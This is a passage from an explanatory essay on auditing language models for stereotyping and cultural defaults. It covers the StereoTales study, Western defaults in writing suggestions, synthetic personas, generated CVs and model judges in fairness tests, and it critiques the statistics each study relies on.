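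The objection is serious because real people also use words that look like stereotypes to describe themselves. In Narayanan Venkit and colleagues' survey, the marked words of the Asian participants included "maths" and "anime". Someone who saw only the list might have thought a model had produced it. With 26 participants, one or two enthusiasts could account for either word. Still, a rule that banned such words from generated text would also ban some truthful self-descriptions.

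How often a detail appears is better evidence of stereotyping than whether it appears at all. Suppose 12 of 100 Latino people mention their heritage when they describe an ordinary day, and 85 of 100 matched personas written by a model do. Some of the personas should mention heritage, but the model includes it about seven times as often as the people do. The human descriptions need to come from members of the group writing about themselves, because outsiders may share the model's stereotypes.

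A detail's relevance to the request also matters. A headscarf is a natural detail in a story about a Muslim wedding, but it has little to do with a profile of a Middle Eastern accountant's software needs. If the detail appears equally often in both, the model is probably responding to the identity rather than the task. An auditor can test this by keeping the identity fixed and changing the subject to one such as tax returns or a broken boiler.

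Even an accurate detail can appear more often in descriptions of one group than another. Women in software do work in a mostly male field, so a biography that mentions barriers may be accurate. Mickel and colleagues had no human-written biographies for comparison, so they show that the models describe women and men differently but not that the models exaggerate a real difference. A sample of biographies that engineers wrote for their own websites would help to test for exaggeration. If 10% of the women mention barriers and 70% of the generated women's biographies do, the models' higher rate can't be justified as accurate.

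People in the group may still disagree about what they want. Some Black women may like a strong, resilient heroine, while others may be tired of her. An auditor can ask them to rate whole sets of stories instead of single ones, because someone who reads one story can't tell that the next 50 have the same kind of heroine.

Whether generated text harms readers is a separate question from how it describes people. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes what a system does with its words, such as stereotyping a group, from the effects of those words. To study the effects, researchers could randomly assign readers to a set of generated biographies of people from one group or to a more varied set, then ask what they expect of a new colleague from that group.

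## Testing in other languages and cultures

Nearly all the audits described so far used English prompts, and most used American categories. An auditor who wants to know how a model writes in Hindi or Portuguese can't simply translate those audits. On a British form, "Asian" usually suggests a family from India, Pakistan or Bangladesh, while many Americans use the word mainly for East Asians. In Mexico, "Hispanic" describes nearly everyone, so it is of little use for comparing groups. An audit using American racial categories would have missed the skew in caste and religion in the Indian ritual stories that Seth and colleagues collected, because almost every character would have counted as Asian.

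Grammar can also distort tests for gender bias. An English prompt can ask for a story about an engineer without indicating gender, but the Spanish word is either masculine (*ingeniero*) or feminine (*ingeniera*). The masculine form is also the generic one, so the noun's gender may be the only reason a model writes about a man. Asking for "a person who works in engineering" avoids this, but *persona* is grammatically feminine whatever the person's gender, so a program that counts feminine word endings would overcount women. Turkish has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", so counting pronouns doesn't reveal the characters' genders. Hindi verbs often change with the speaker's gender, so a first-person story may have to reveal the narrator's gender where an English one could leave it open.

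In *EuroGEST*, Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues (2025) extended an existing test of 16 gender stereotypes to English and 29 other European languages, using translation software, automatic quality checks and rules that infer gender from word forms. Human reviewers found the translations and gender labels highly accurate. Rowe and colleagues used the dataset to evaluate 24 models. The dataset tests stereotyped reasoning about gender but doesn't test free writing.

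### StereoTales

*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) tested free writing in ten languages: English, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Dutch, Ukrainian, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. Native speakers translated all the prompts by hand. Most of the researchers work at Giskard, a company that sells tests of AI systems.

Each prompt asks for a story of about 200 words and specifies one attribute of the main character, such as "a non-binary person" or "a person with a low income". The 19 attributes have 79 possible values in total, and each value appears in 36 situations, from a family dinner to a robbery. That makes 2,844 prompts per language. With ten languages and 23 models, the total is about 654,000 stories.

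The prompts also include an instruction to reveal details such as the character's age, ethnicity, sexual orientation, religion and immigration status. This instruction may change what the models write, as an ethnicity field on a form may, but without it many stories would have contained few details to label.

Three small language models from OpenAI and Google then extracted all 19 attributes from each story. If no two models agreed on an attribute, or the story gave no evidence for it, it was recorded as "unknown".

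To find associations, the researchers made a table for each model and each pair of attributes, such as religion and occupation. They kept only the tables with a significant association and at least a medium Cramér's V, in a version corrected for the way chance inflates it. Within those tables they tested each pair of values with *Fisher's exact test*. Suppose that ten stories about Jewish characters and ten about Christian characters state a job, that five of the 20 characters work in finance, and that all five are Jewish. If religion had nothing to do with the job, the probability of this would be

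$$\binom{10}{5}\Big/\binom{20}{5}=\frac{252}{15{,}504}\approx 0.016$$

The result for the five finance workers would pass an ordinary 5% test, but six religions and 11 occupational fields make 66 pairs, and about three of them could pass by chance. The researchers therefore applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction. If only one of the 66 pairs stands out, its p-value has to be below about 0.00016, so the finance result wouldn't pass.

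An association also had to be large. The measure of size is the *lift*:

$$\text{lift}(a,b)=\frac{P(b\mid a)}{P(b)}$$

Here $a$ is the value fixed by the prompt and $b$ is a value the model added. Suppose a model writes 300 stories about women, 300 about men and 300 about non-binary people, and 20 of the women, 10 of the men and 180 of the non-binary people work in the arts. The share among non-binary people is 180/300, or 60%. The share among all 900 characters is 210/900, or 23.3%. The lift is 60/23.3, or about 2.6, which is above the researchers' minimum of 2.

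This number understates the contrast, because the non-binary characters are also part of the average. They are 12 times as likely to work in the arts as the other characters, 5% of whom do. Even if no woman or man worked in the arts, the lift would be only 3. With two equally common values, such as disabled and not disabled, the lift can't exceed 2, so an association would reach the minimum of 2 only if the trait never appeared in the other group. Some published lifts are above these limits, probably because the researchers left out stories with unknown values, which makes the groups unequal. The same minimum is still much harder to reach for disability than for occupation. The minimum also hides some familiar stereotypes. The link between men and manual trades appears in all ten languages with an average lift of 1.7, but only one model reaches 2 when the languages are pooled.

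Like the representation ratio, lift is erratic for rare traits. In one model's stories, the lift between being a child and being asexual is 116.7. A value that high is possible only if the table contains at most 18 children among the 2,160 stories that specify an age.

### What the models had in common

Pooling the ten languages gave 784 associations. A panel of 247 people rated them, and 118 (15%) counted as harmful. On the project's website, Le Jeune and colleagues list them all with the number of models in which each appeared. These are some of the harmful ones:

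| The prompt specifies | The model tends to add | Models (of 23) | Lift | Average harm rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-binary | Arts and creative work | 23 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Low income | Basic education | 23 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Conservative | Retired | 23 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Business, finance or law | Jewish | 12 | 8.8 | 3.7 |
| Christian | Basic education | 12 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Rural | Retired | 6 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
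| Urban | Childless | 5 | 3.9 | 4.3 |

Of the 118 harmful associations, six appeared in all 23 models, 24 appeared in at least 12, and 32 appeared in only one. Some stereotypes are therefore common across models, but fewer than the general claim that models share stereotypes might suggest.

Every model produced some harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 38, although it scores 99.7% on the multiple-choice bias test BBQ. Models that users rank more highly tended to produce slightly more harmful associations (a rank correlation of 0.48). This may be because models that write better put more detail into 200 words, which gives the extraction models more to extract.

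The lift compares a model's characters with one another, not with a real population, so it can show that poor characters have less schooling than rich ones but not whether the gap is larger than in real life. The panel thought this pattern was common in reality but still rated it harmful. It rated the link between finance and Jewish characters as both harmful and unrealistic, which makes that link much easier to object to.

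### How the stories change with the language

The language of the prompt strongly affects where the characters come from:

| Language | Most common region of origin | Next most common |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | South Asia, 83.6% | North America, 2.7% |
| Portuguese | Latin America, 79.5% | South Asia, 3.0% |
| Spanish | Latin America, 66.7% | Europe, 9.3% |
| Arabic | Middle East, 47.5% | North Africa, 24.9% |
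| Chinese | East Asia, 46.9% | North America, 17.4% |
| English | Latin America, 37.4% | North America, 33.3% |
| French | Europe, 31.1% | North Africa, 24.1% |

The prompts account for some of these figures. In each language, 36 of the 2,844 prompts (1.3%) specify a given region as the character's origin. Europe's share of the Portuguese stories is 2.7%, so a reader in Lisbon who asked for a story would hardly ever get a character from Portugal. Europe's share of the English stories is only 4.2%.

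The large share of Latin American characters in the English stories is harder to interpret. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that post-training may have increased it. But the percentages leave out stories that don't state a character's origin, and a model may mention origin mainly when the character is an immigrant. In that case, many of the characters left out would be North American.

To compare stereotypes across languages, the researchers dropped the minimum lift requirement because lift depends on how common each group is in a language. They counted only associations that appeared in at least two models. In a typical model, about half of the harmful associations appeared in at most two of the ten languages. Harmless ones, such as the link between old age and retirement, were more widespread.

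Small samples can make a stereotype look local even when it exists in every language tested. Each model wrote only 36 stories per attribute value in each language. Suppose a weak association exists in all ten languages and has a 20% chance of reaching significance in any one of them. If it reaches significance at all, there is a 64% chance that it does so in only one or two languages.

A more direct test compared how often models wrote harmful associations about the same group in different languages. Before running it, the researchers listed the majority groups and vulnerable minorities for each language. They expected models to write more harmful associations about a group in the languages where it is a minority. In English, the median model wrote 2.6 more harmful associations about Latin Americans than its average in the other languages, and only one of the 23 models wrote fewer. French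 and Italian stories had more about sub-Saharan Africans, and Dutch stories had more about people from the Middle East.

Only seven of the 26 comparisons for minorities with enough data showed the expected increase, while 15 showed no significant difference and four showed a decrease. Harmful associations about Muslims did not increase significantly in any of the languages where the researchers expected an increase, including French, Dutch and Hindi. The results support the view that language changes which groups a model stereotypes, but they do not support a general rule that models stereotype whichever groups are locally vulnerable.

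The majority groups mostly had fewer harmful associations in their own languages, as South Asians did in Hindi. This may be partly arithmetic, because when 84% of all characters are South Asian, the South Asian share of poor characters can't be much higher.

Christians were the exception. In all seven languages where the researchers treated Christianity as the majority religion, the models wrote more harmful associations about Christians. Most of these concerned poor education or illiteracy rather than belief. This seems to be because of the kind of characters the models make Christian. In the English stories, 78% of Christian characters had low incomes, 46% were of Latin American origin and 42% did manual work. Someone who audited only for religious bias would have mistaken a stereotype about class and migration for hostility to Christians.

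French, Italian and Dutch also shared many harmful associations, and they grouped together in 81% of runs when the researchers repeatedly resampled the data. Dutch belongs to a different language family from the other two, so grammar and vocabulary are unlikely to explain the overlap. The number of harmful associations had no clear relation to the amount of web text in a language. Italian, for example, had 171, while English had 150.

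### Who decides what is harmful

All 247 raters lived in the United Kingdom, and 90% of them were white. They read a one-sentence description of each association in English, without seeing the stories. British raters may not recognise a slur against a group in Ukraine or Uttar Pradesh, so the panel probably missed some harmful associations in other languages.

Le Jeune and colleagues defend using raters from only one country by arguing that raters from many countries would have disagreed so much that their scores cancelled out. That is a good reason not to average everyone's scores together, but separate panels in Delhi, Cairo and Paris would have avoided the problem and shown where opinions differ. Others could add such panels using the published data.

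New raters couldn't record what the categories leave out. The 19 attributes include geographic origin but not race or caste, and the list of religions omits Sikhism. A Black woman born in Paris to French parents would be recorded as European, and a Dalit character would be recorded the same way as a Brahmin unless they differed in another attribute, such as income.

The "harmful" label also rests on noisy ratings. About eight people rated each association, and it counts as harmful if the median rating is at least 4. A bare majority of raters is enough to reach this threshold, though the researchers call it conservative. If four out of seven raters choose 4 and the others choose 1, the median is 4 but the average is only 2.7. This is probably how "rural" and "retired" ended up on the list with an average of 2.9, just below the neutral point. Childless city-dwellers also got a higher harm rating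 than Jewish financiers, a ranking few people would defend on reflection.

The extraction step has had even less checking. The researchers compared the software's labels with their own for 30 stories in English and French. The labels conflicted for 4.8% of attributes overall and for 10% of religions. With only 30 stories, the true error rate for religions could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 27%. Nobody has published a check for the other eight languages.

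The researchers also had the 23 models rate the associations. The models' average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the panel's and were 0.11 points lower on the five-point scale. The models rated stereotypes about age, education, income, religion and immigration as less harmful than the panel did, by 0.13 to 0.31 points, and those about gender as slightly more harmful, by 0.12. Le Jeune and colleagues call the first group blind spots, which is a strong term for differences of less than a third of a point, measured against one British panel. The direction of the differences is still interesting, because developers and researchers have paid far more attention to gender than to class.

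The models' ratings of associations as harmful or harmless matched the human panel's 77% of the time. Rating all 784 pooled associations as harmless would have matched the panel more often, 85% of the time. Every model also rated some of its own associations as harmful, much as GPT-3.5 rejected its own stereotyped sentences about nurses and surgeons.

Giskard benefits commercially if customers believe that models fail such tests. Le Jeune and Rivera Campos (2026) titled the company's own account *Every frontier LLM generates harmful stereotypes in open-ended generation*. LeMagIT's *Tous les grands modèles d'IA véhiculent des stéréotypes « préjudiciables » (étude)* (2026) connected the study with Google's nationality searches that August. Giskard's title is accurate under the study's definition, but a reader who sees only the title will probably imagine something worse than pensioners being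 portrayed as conservative. To its credit, Giskard has published the stories, labels and ratings, so anyone can recount them with a stricter definition.

### Whose food and whose holidays

A model can give a character the right nationality but add details that don't fit the culture. The hero of an Arabic story set in Cairo may eat pancakes for breakfast. *Cultural defaults* are the foods, names, holidays and family arrangements that a model supplies when the prompt specifies none. Demographic labels don't capture them. StereoTales, for example, recorded whether characters were married and had children, but not whether grandparents lived with them.

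The distinction helps to reconcile two findings. In StereoTales's Arabic stories, nearly three-quarters of the characters with a known origin came from the Middle East or North Africa. Yet *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) cites earlier research in which models trained and tested in Arabic still showed a Western bias. Both can be true if models create local characters but describe their lives with Western details.

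Agarwal and colleagues observed Western defaults in GPT-4o when they used it to suggest completions as people typed. When Indian participants began to write about their favourite food, the first suggestion was always pizza or sushi. For a favourite festival, it was always Christmas. For a favourite public figure, it was a Westerner in all but one case, and it never matched the person the participant ended up writing about. Sushi is Japanese, so "Western" here includes foreign food that someone in an American city might order.

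The model did switch to Indian suggestions once the text contained an Indian cue. An auditor should therefore test the same request with and without a place name, and in more than one language. Comparing an English story set in Cairo with an Arabic story that names no place would help show whether local details come from the language or the setting.

Auditors should count labels such as "traditional" separately. One participant who used the suggestions wrote that on the morning of Diwali "we eat traditional Indian breakfast items". People rarely describe their own breakfast that way unless they are explaining it to a foreigner. To test whether a model uses the word only for certain cultures, an auditor could ask for stories about weddings in Ohio, Bavaria and Rajasthan and count how many in each set describe the food, clothes or customs as traditional. Bavaria is a useful control because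 its weddings can also involve distinctive local dress.

### How defaults pass into people's own writing

Agarwal and colleagues presented their experiment in 2025 at CHI, a conference on human–computer interaction. They recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all of whom had lived in one country their whole lives. Each person wrote three short texts in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and a fourth asking a boss for two weeks' leave. They randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to receive suggestions of up to ten words, which participants could accept with one key.

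Participants accepted only 12% of the suggestions they saw, but these made up 53% of the Indians' text and 42% of the Americans'. With suggestions, the Indians finished 35% faster and the Americans 30% faster. The suggestions also made the two groups' writing more alike. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the average similarity between an Indian and an American text on the same topic rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them.

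The researchers compared texts when only one group had suggestions, to see which group's writing had moved towards the other's. Suggestions made Indian writers' texts more similar to those of unaided Americans by 0.22 standard deviations, and American writers' texts more similar to those of unaided Indians by 0.12. This fits the idea that the suggestions are closer to American habits, though the researchers didn't test whether the two effects differ by more than chance.

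A simple classifier identified the writer's country correctly 90.6% of the time when people wrote without suggestions and 83.5% of the time when they wrote with them. For the emails to a boss, which mention no festivals or dishes, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Guessing "Indian" for every email in the group with suggestions would have been right 55% of the time. The suggestions therefore changed phrasing as well as topics.

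The significance tests overstate the strength of the evidence. The similarity test treats 6,960 pairs of texts as independent, although they come from 118 people. The claim that Indians had to correct suggestions in more of their texts (63.5% against 59.4%) has even weaker support. The researchers estimated each percentage 100 times by resampling, then tested the estimates as though they were 100 separate observations. The spread of the estimates implies a standard error of about 6 percentage points for the difference, so the 4-point gap could easily be due to chance.

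The suggestions had no clear effect on what people chose to write about. Three of the 36 Indian participants who had suggestions picked sushi, compared with none of the 24 who didn't, but all three would be in the group with suggestions 21% of the time by chance alone. The share who chose Christmas barely changed, from 3 of 24 without suggestions to 5 of 36 with them. Most people ignored the first suggestion and wrote about what they liked.

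Participants with suggestions described festivals and food differently from those without, though. One participant without suggestions wrote that people celebrate Diwali by worshipping the goddess Laxmi, lighting earthen lamps and honouring cows. One with suggestions wrote of lights, sweets, new clothes and "joyous celebrations", which could describe a festival almost anywhere. Another participant without suggestions described biryani in the Malabar style and listed the pickle and chutney that go with it, while one with suggestions praised its "rich flavors and spices". The researchers picked these examples by hand, so they illustrate the change but don't show how common it is.

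The Indian and American participants' texts may have become more alike simply because the same model helped to write them, whatever culture its defaults reflect. The suggestions also made Americans' texts more similar to one another. To test this explanation, the study could have given another group of Indian participants suggestions from a model instructed to write for Indian readers. If their texts had stayed distinct from the Americans', the cause would be GPT-4o's defaults, and otherwise it would be the use of a shared assistant.

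### Whether survey answers can measure a model's culture

Counting dishes and festivals is slow, and most of them have no reference distribution. Values surveys seem to offer a shortcut. Researchers have asked people in many countries the same questions about matters such as tradition and authority, so an auditor can ask a model those questions and see which country's answers are closest to the model's. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus et al., 2023) takes a survey-style approach, and Le Jeune and colleagues list it among the multiple-choice tests.

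Surveys can distinguish groups of people. When Agarwal and colleagues gave participants a short values survey, Indians and Americans differed significantly on eight of the ten values, including power, tradition and conformity. Survey-based testing also covers many countries at little cost, and its reference figures come from real people instead of an auditor's idea of what is typically Indian.

A model's answers may depend more on the question than on any stable outlook. Le Jeune and colleagues describe two studies that suggest this. Boelaert and colleagues (2025) found that models' answers to opinion polls varied too little and had a bias that changed randomly from topic to topic. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that rephrasing a yes-or-no question could reverse a model's verdict on a moral dilemma.

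Suppose the average answer to a ten-point question is 4 in one country and 6 in another. If a model answers 4 when the scale runs upwards and the equivalent of 6 when it runs downwards, the country it appears to match depends on the direction of the scale. People are also sensitive to wording, but a national survey uses the same form for everyone and compares the results with other countries' answers to that form. A model may react to the form in a way that no population does.

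Surveys can still be useful despite this instability, but a single score from one wording means little. An auditor would need to reorder the options, rephrase the questions and report how much these changes affect which country's answers the model's most resemble. Even a stable score would only measure how a model answers surveys. To find out whether it also predicts how a model writes, researchers could test several models and check whether those with answers closest to India's average are also less likely to suggest Christmas to an Indian writer.

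## When a model writes or grades the fairness test

To test whether a hiring tool treats applicants fairly, an auditor needs hundreds of CVs that differ only in the applicant's identity, and writing them by hand is slow. Auditors therefore increasingly ask a language model to write the CVs, or to invent the patients, customers or questions for other tests. Often a model grades the results too. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by data scientists at the staffing company ManpowerGroup, generates its CVs because companies retrain their matching software too often for hand-written ones to keep up.

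A model that invents test cases has the same defaults as a model that invents characters, so the test can contain the skew it is supposed to detect. Researchers often don't specify whom their invented people represent. *Whose Personae?* (2025) reviewed 63 studies that used synthetic personas and found that 27 targeted an undifferentiated "general population" and only 22 explicitly discussed representativeness.

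### People missing from the test

Suppose a chatbot gives wrong answers to 5% of majority users and 15% of minority users, and the minority makes up 14% of its real users. An auditor has a model invent 1,000 test users, but only 2% of them belong to the minority.

| Minority share of the test | Minority users | Errors overall | Margin of error for the minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 5.2% | ±16 points |
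| 14% | 140 | 6.4% | ±6 points |

The overall error rate is too low by 1.2 points, but the wide margin of error for the minority is a bigger problem. With 20 minority users, the auditor should expect three errors. In about 18% of such tests there will be one error or none, and the chatbot will appear to serve the minority at least as well as the majority. Weighting the 20 users as if they were 140 would correct the expected overall rate, but the estimate of the minority's error rate would still be based on 20 people.

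A share of 2% is plausible. In van der Linden and colleagues' audit, Black people made up 0.3% of the invented workers in the median occupation, or about three in every 1,000.

One remedy is to take the demographics from official statistics and let the model write only the descriptions. The chipmaker NVIDIA did this for Nemotron-Personas-Korea, a dataset of one million invented Korean adults that it released in April 2026. In *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, Song and Hong (2026) divided these people into 204 cells by sex, age group and province, and compared them with official figures using the *total variation distance*:

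$$\text{TVD}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_c |q_c-p_c|$$

Here $p_c$ is a cell's official share and $q_c$ is its share of the dataset. If the official shares of three cells are 50%, 30% and 20% and their dataset shares are 52%, 29% and 19%, the distance is half of 2 + 1 + 1, or 2 points. For any group formed by combining cells, the dataset share differs from the official share by at most this distance.

The dataset differed from the April 2026 population register by 1.81 points, about the margin of error of a survey of 2,900 people. It differed from the 2024 census of Korean nationals by only 0.56 points, which is within the range expected by chance when drawing a million people from the census figures. The register itself moved by 1.60 points between January 2025 and April 2026, so even a perfect dataset would soon be out of date. The difference is easy to correct, though. Song and Hong matched the April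 register exactly by multiplying each cell's weight by a factor between 0.87 and 1.24.

This is a good result for sex, age and province, but it doesn't hold for every combination of traits. According to the dataset's documentation, sex, income, education and field of study influence a person's occupation independently. Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, examined the effect of this assumption on the data. Women are 29% of the machine operators in the dataset but 10% in official statistics, and 40% of the managers but 19% in official statistics. About 1.1% of the dataset's men aged 19 to 25 are on active military duty. Bae estimates the real figure for men aged 19 to 22, the age of conscription, at 26% to 29%.

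The problem also varies by country. In the American version of the dataset, about half of the construction labourers are women, compared with 4% in the US census survey. The French version was within Bae's tolerance for all six occupational groups when compared with the French labour survey. Bae warns against ranking the countries, because the countries' statistics use different occupational categories.

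These errors make the dataset less accurate as a test population, even though they run against the stereotype. A test of a service for young soldiers would include hardly any soldiers, although the dataset has almost exactly the right number of young men.

### Test users who are caricatures

A test set written by a model can include the right share of older people and still give the wrong failure rate if the model writes them all alike. Suppose a bank tests its chatbot on invented customers over 70. Of the bank's real customers over 70, 30% are new to online banking and 70% are experienced. The chatbot fails 5% of the beginners and 20% of the experienced customers, because it treats everyone over 70 as a beginner. Its real failure rate for this age group is 15.5%. If a model writes 95% of the invented customers as beginners, the test gives a failure rate of 5.75%. Reweighting by age can't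 correct this, because the share of customers over 70 was already right.

Kim and Cho (2026), in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, looked for this fault in NVIDIA's Korean personas. They had Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and EXAONE, a model from the Korean company LG, each answer a national media survey as about 8,000 personas. Each prompt gave the persona's age, sex, province, job and education, and described their background and hobbies. Kim and Cho compared the models' answers with those 8,693 real people gave in 2024.

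On eight yes-or-no questions about topics such as streaming, messaging and generative AI, Gemini's percentages were off by 17.0 points on average and EXAONE's by 13.8, though both models ranked the activities in roughly the right order. Gemini's errors also followed an age stereotype. It underestimated video streaming use among people in their sixties by 64 points. EXAONE's errors varied less steeply with age, but it answered "yes" too often overall, so the type of distortion depends on which model simulates the respondents.

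Some errors of this kind can come from the wording of a question rather than from a stereotype. The survey calls short videos a "short-form OTT service", and in Korea "OTT" suggests subscription services such as Netflix. When Kim and Cho instead named YouTube Shorts, Instagram Reels and TikTok, the share of Gemini's personas who watched short videos rose from 31.6% to 76.8%. An auditor who saw only the first figure might have blamed the model's view of Koreans, when the model had partly just taken "OTT" literally. Kim and Cho didn't test the new wording on real people or check whether the age pattern remained.

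Real survey answers can correct the personas' answers, but may also make the personas unnecessary. Kim and Cho used 30% of the survey's real answers to adjust the models' answers, which cut the average error across groups defined by age and sex from 18.3 to 4.9 points for Gemini and from 15.1 to 4.4 for EXAONE. Using the same real answers without a model gave an error of 3.6 points. The adjusted personas had a lower error than the best method that used real answers alone only when fewer than roughly 250 to 860 real answers were available, and then by at most 2.3 points.

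Kim and Cho cite other studies with better results. In an American study, GPT-3 reproduced patterns of political opinion reasonably well when given people's demographic backgrounds. In later work, models did better with detailed accounts from real individuals than with demographics alone. Opinions that follow party lines may be easier to predict from a short profile than media habits that change every year. For example, the use of generative AI in the Korean survey rose from 13.7% in 2024 to 31.6% in 2025.

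Unlikely combinations of traits may make caricature worse. Amidei and colleagues cite research in which models showed more bias when a persona's traits rarely occur together in real surveys. A dataset that assigns occupations without regard to how sex and education interact will contain many such personas, and their unrealistic traits could make their behavior more caricatured too.

### Changes that nobody asked for

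If an auditor preparing a paired test asks a model to write one CV for John and another for Sarah, the two CVs describe different careers.

*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, *Nature*, 2025) measured how different those careers are. Most of the study concerns online images, videos and text, which portray women as younger than men, although US census data show no systematic age difference in the workforce. For the part on CVs, the researchers had ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) write CVs for 54 occupations in June 2024. They used 16 women's names and 16 men's names, chosen to be similar in popularity, familiarity, ethnicity and the age they suggest, and generated 20 CVs for each name and occupation, or 34,560 in total.

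On average, the women in these CVs were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years later and had 0.92 years less relevant experience. Guilbeault and colleagues also requested CVs without giving a name or gender. The applicants in these were, on average, older than the named women and younger than the named men.

The size of the gap is a little uncertain. The regression controls for each applicant's name as well as gender, but every name belongs to only one gender, so the two effects are hard to separate. A further set of CVs, for which ChatGPT chose the names and genders itself, supports the result. In that set, the men were 1.3 years older than the women and had graduated 1.2 years earlier.

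Guilbeault and colleagues then had the same model score every CV from 1 to 100. Older applicants got higher scores (a correlation of 0.27), and age raised men's scores more than women's. Older men scored highest, but young women outscored young men.

The effects on the scores are small. With name and occupation held constant, each additional year of age was associated with about 0.04 more points, so a gap of 1.6 years would correspond to less than a tenth of a point. For men, each year was associated with another 0.04 points, or 1.2 points over 30 years, which could matter on a shortlist where most scores are above 85. Preferring older applicants may be partly reasonable, since they usually have more experience, and the published analysis doesn't separate age from experience.

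For an auditor, the differences between the CVs matter more than the scores. Suppose a company's hiring tool ignores names and adds 2 points for each year of experience. If the auditor tests it on CVs like these, men will score about 1.8 points higher, and the tool will look biased even though it is fair. An auditor using the same CVs would also miss a 1.8-point bias in favour of women. GPT-4o mini is an old model and newer ones may add other details, so the auditor has to check the CVs.

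Summaries can introduce the same kind of change. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) reports that changing only the name on a CV altered how a model's summary framed the candidate. The resulting scores differed mainly at the extremes, even where group averages were equal. Opposite effects cancel out in an average, so an audit should also report how much the scores within each pair differ.

Yashwant and colleagues recognise this danger. Their system first writes CVs without a name, age or other sign of identity. A second step adds the identity and tells the model to keep the skills and experience the same. To check that it did, they propose measuring how far each version's match with the job has moved:

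$$\Delta=|s(\text{version},\text{job})-s(\text{base},\text{job})|$$

This check is weak because $s$ is the score from the ranking software under test. If the software marks women down, $\Delta$ will be large even when the CVs are perfectly matched. If the model drops a qualification that the software ignores, $\Delta$ will be zero. A useful check has to be independent of the software. One example is to compare the dates, degrees and employers in the two CVs.

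Their example also changes several traits at once. The first version describes an older woman who lives far away and speaks English, while the baseline is a young man who lives nearby and speaks only French. All nine versions differ from the baseline in at least two of five traits, so a difference in rank can't be traced to any one of them.

### Whose judgement a model judge reproduces

When a model grades the answers, its ratings may be closer to some people's views than to others'. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* tested this with 23 openly available models and 7,210 English texts, which human annotators had rated on five-point scales for offensiveness, politeness or intimacy. The models' probabilities for the five ratings were then compared with how the annotators in each demographic group had spread their ratings:

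$$s=1-\frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}|P_k-Q_k|$$

$P_k$ is the model's total probability for ratings up to $k$, and $Q_k$ is the share of the group's annotators who gave ratings up to $k$. The score is 1 when the two match perfectly.

Without any demographic instruction, the models matched White annotators better than Black ones, by 0.089 on average for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. The larger gap is equivalent to moving 36% of the probability by one step on the scale. The models usually matched Asian annotators less well than White ones too, but on politeness, half of the instruction-tuned models matched Asian annotators best. They matched men and women almost equally well.

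Much of the gap for base models comes from the number of annotators. Suppose a group is evenly split between ratings 2 and 3, and a model predicts that split. With many annotators, the model scores 1. If only one member rated the text, the rating is either 2 or 3, and the same prediction scores 0.875. Many texts had only one Black or Asian annotator. When the researchers kept one rating per group, the gaps for base models shrank substantially and a few reversed. The gaps for instruction-tuned models also shrank, but all of them still matched White annotators better. Auditors normally use instruction-tuned models as judges, so the order of the groups is better established than the size of the gap.

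In base models, telling the judge to answer as a member of the group concerned improved the match for every group, by 0.014 on average. In instruction-tuned models it had almost no effect on average, but it lowered the match with Black annotators by 0.033, and by 0.074 on offensiveness. When the profile was of a Black woman, the match on offensiveness fell by 0.087.

The instruction moved the ratings by the wrong amounts. For offensiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1, the changes were:

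| Group | How the group's ratings differ from the average | How the profile changed instruction-tuned judges' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

Women rated the comments almost exactly as the average annotator did, but model judges told to answer as a woman rated them clearly more offensive. Even without that instruction, the models tended to rate comments as more offensive than people did, so adding it moved their ratings further from women's.

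The largest of these models has 70 billion parameters, and each had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. Stronger judges may do better, though *LLM-as-a-Demographic* cites an earlier study in which two commercial models' answers were also furthest from those of Black annotators. In StereoTales, too, models rated harm higher than the human panel did on some topics and lower on others.

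The form of the question can produce false findings even when the judge has no strong preference. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) had nine open models choose between pairs of CVs. When the models had to pick a winner, one comparison with Anglo-Australian applicants gave a selection ratio of 0.39, far below the 0.8 that American employment guidelines treat as a warning sign. When the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so at least 94% of the time, and the gap disappeared.

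Chen and Xiao attribute the ratio to the test's design, since the models mostly chose whichever CV came first. Showing each pair in both orders cancels a simple preference for the first CV, so position alone may not explain the ratio. Ties can hide a weak preference, much as "unknown" answers do on the BBQ test. But when the models scored each CV separately, any score difference between ethnic groups that was common to the models was below 0.13 points out of 100. The forced choice probably made a very faint preference, or none, look like serious discrimination. Software that must rank applicants also forces such choices, so the audit should use the same format as the product.

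### Building a test that can be trusted

Invented people are most useful when the model makes up as little as possible about them. The auditor can draw whole combinations of traits, such as age, sex, occupation and education, from census or survey records instead of choosing each trait separately. This keeps the links between traits that Bae found broken. If a small group matters to the verdict, the auditor can include more of its members than its real share, estimate its error rate from them and give them less weight in the overall figure. The auditor can also give the model real messages or interviews from members of the group, used with their consent, which are better to imitate than a list of traits.

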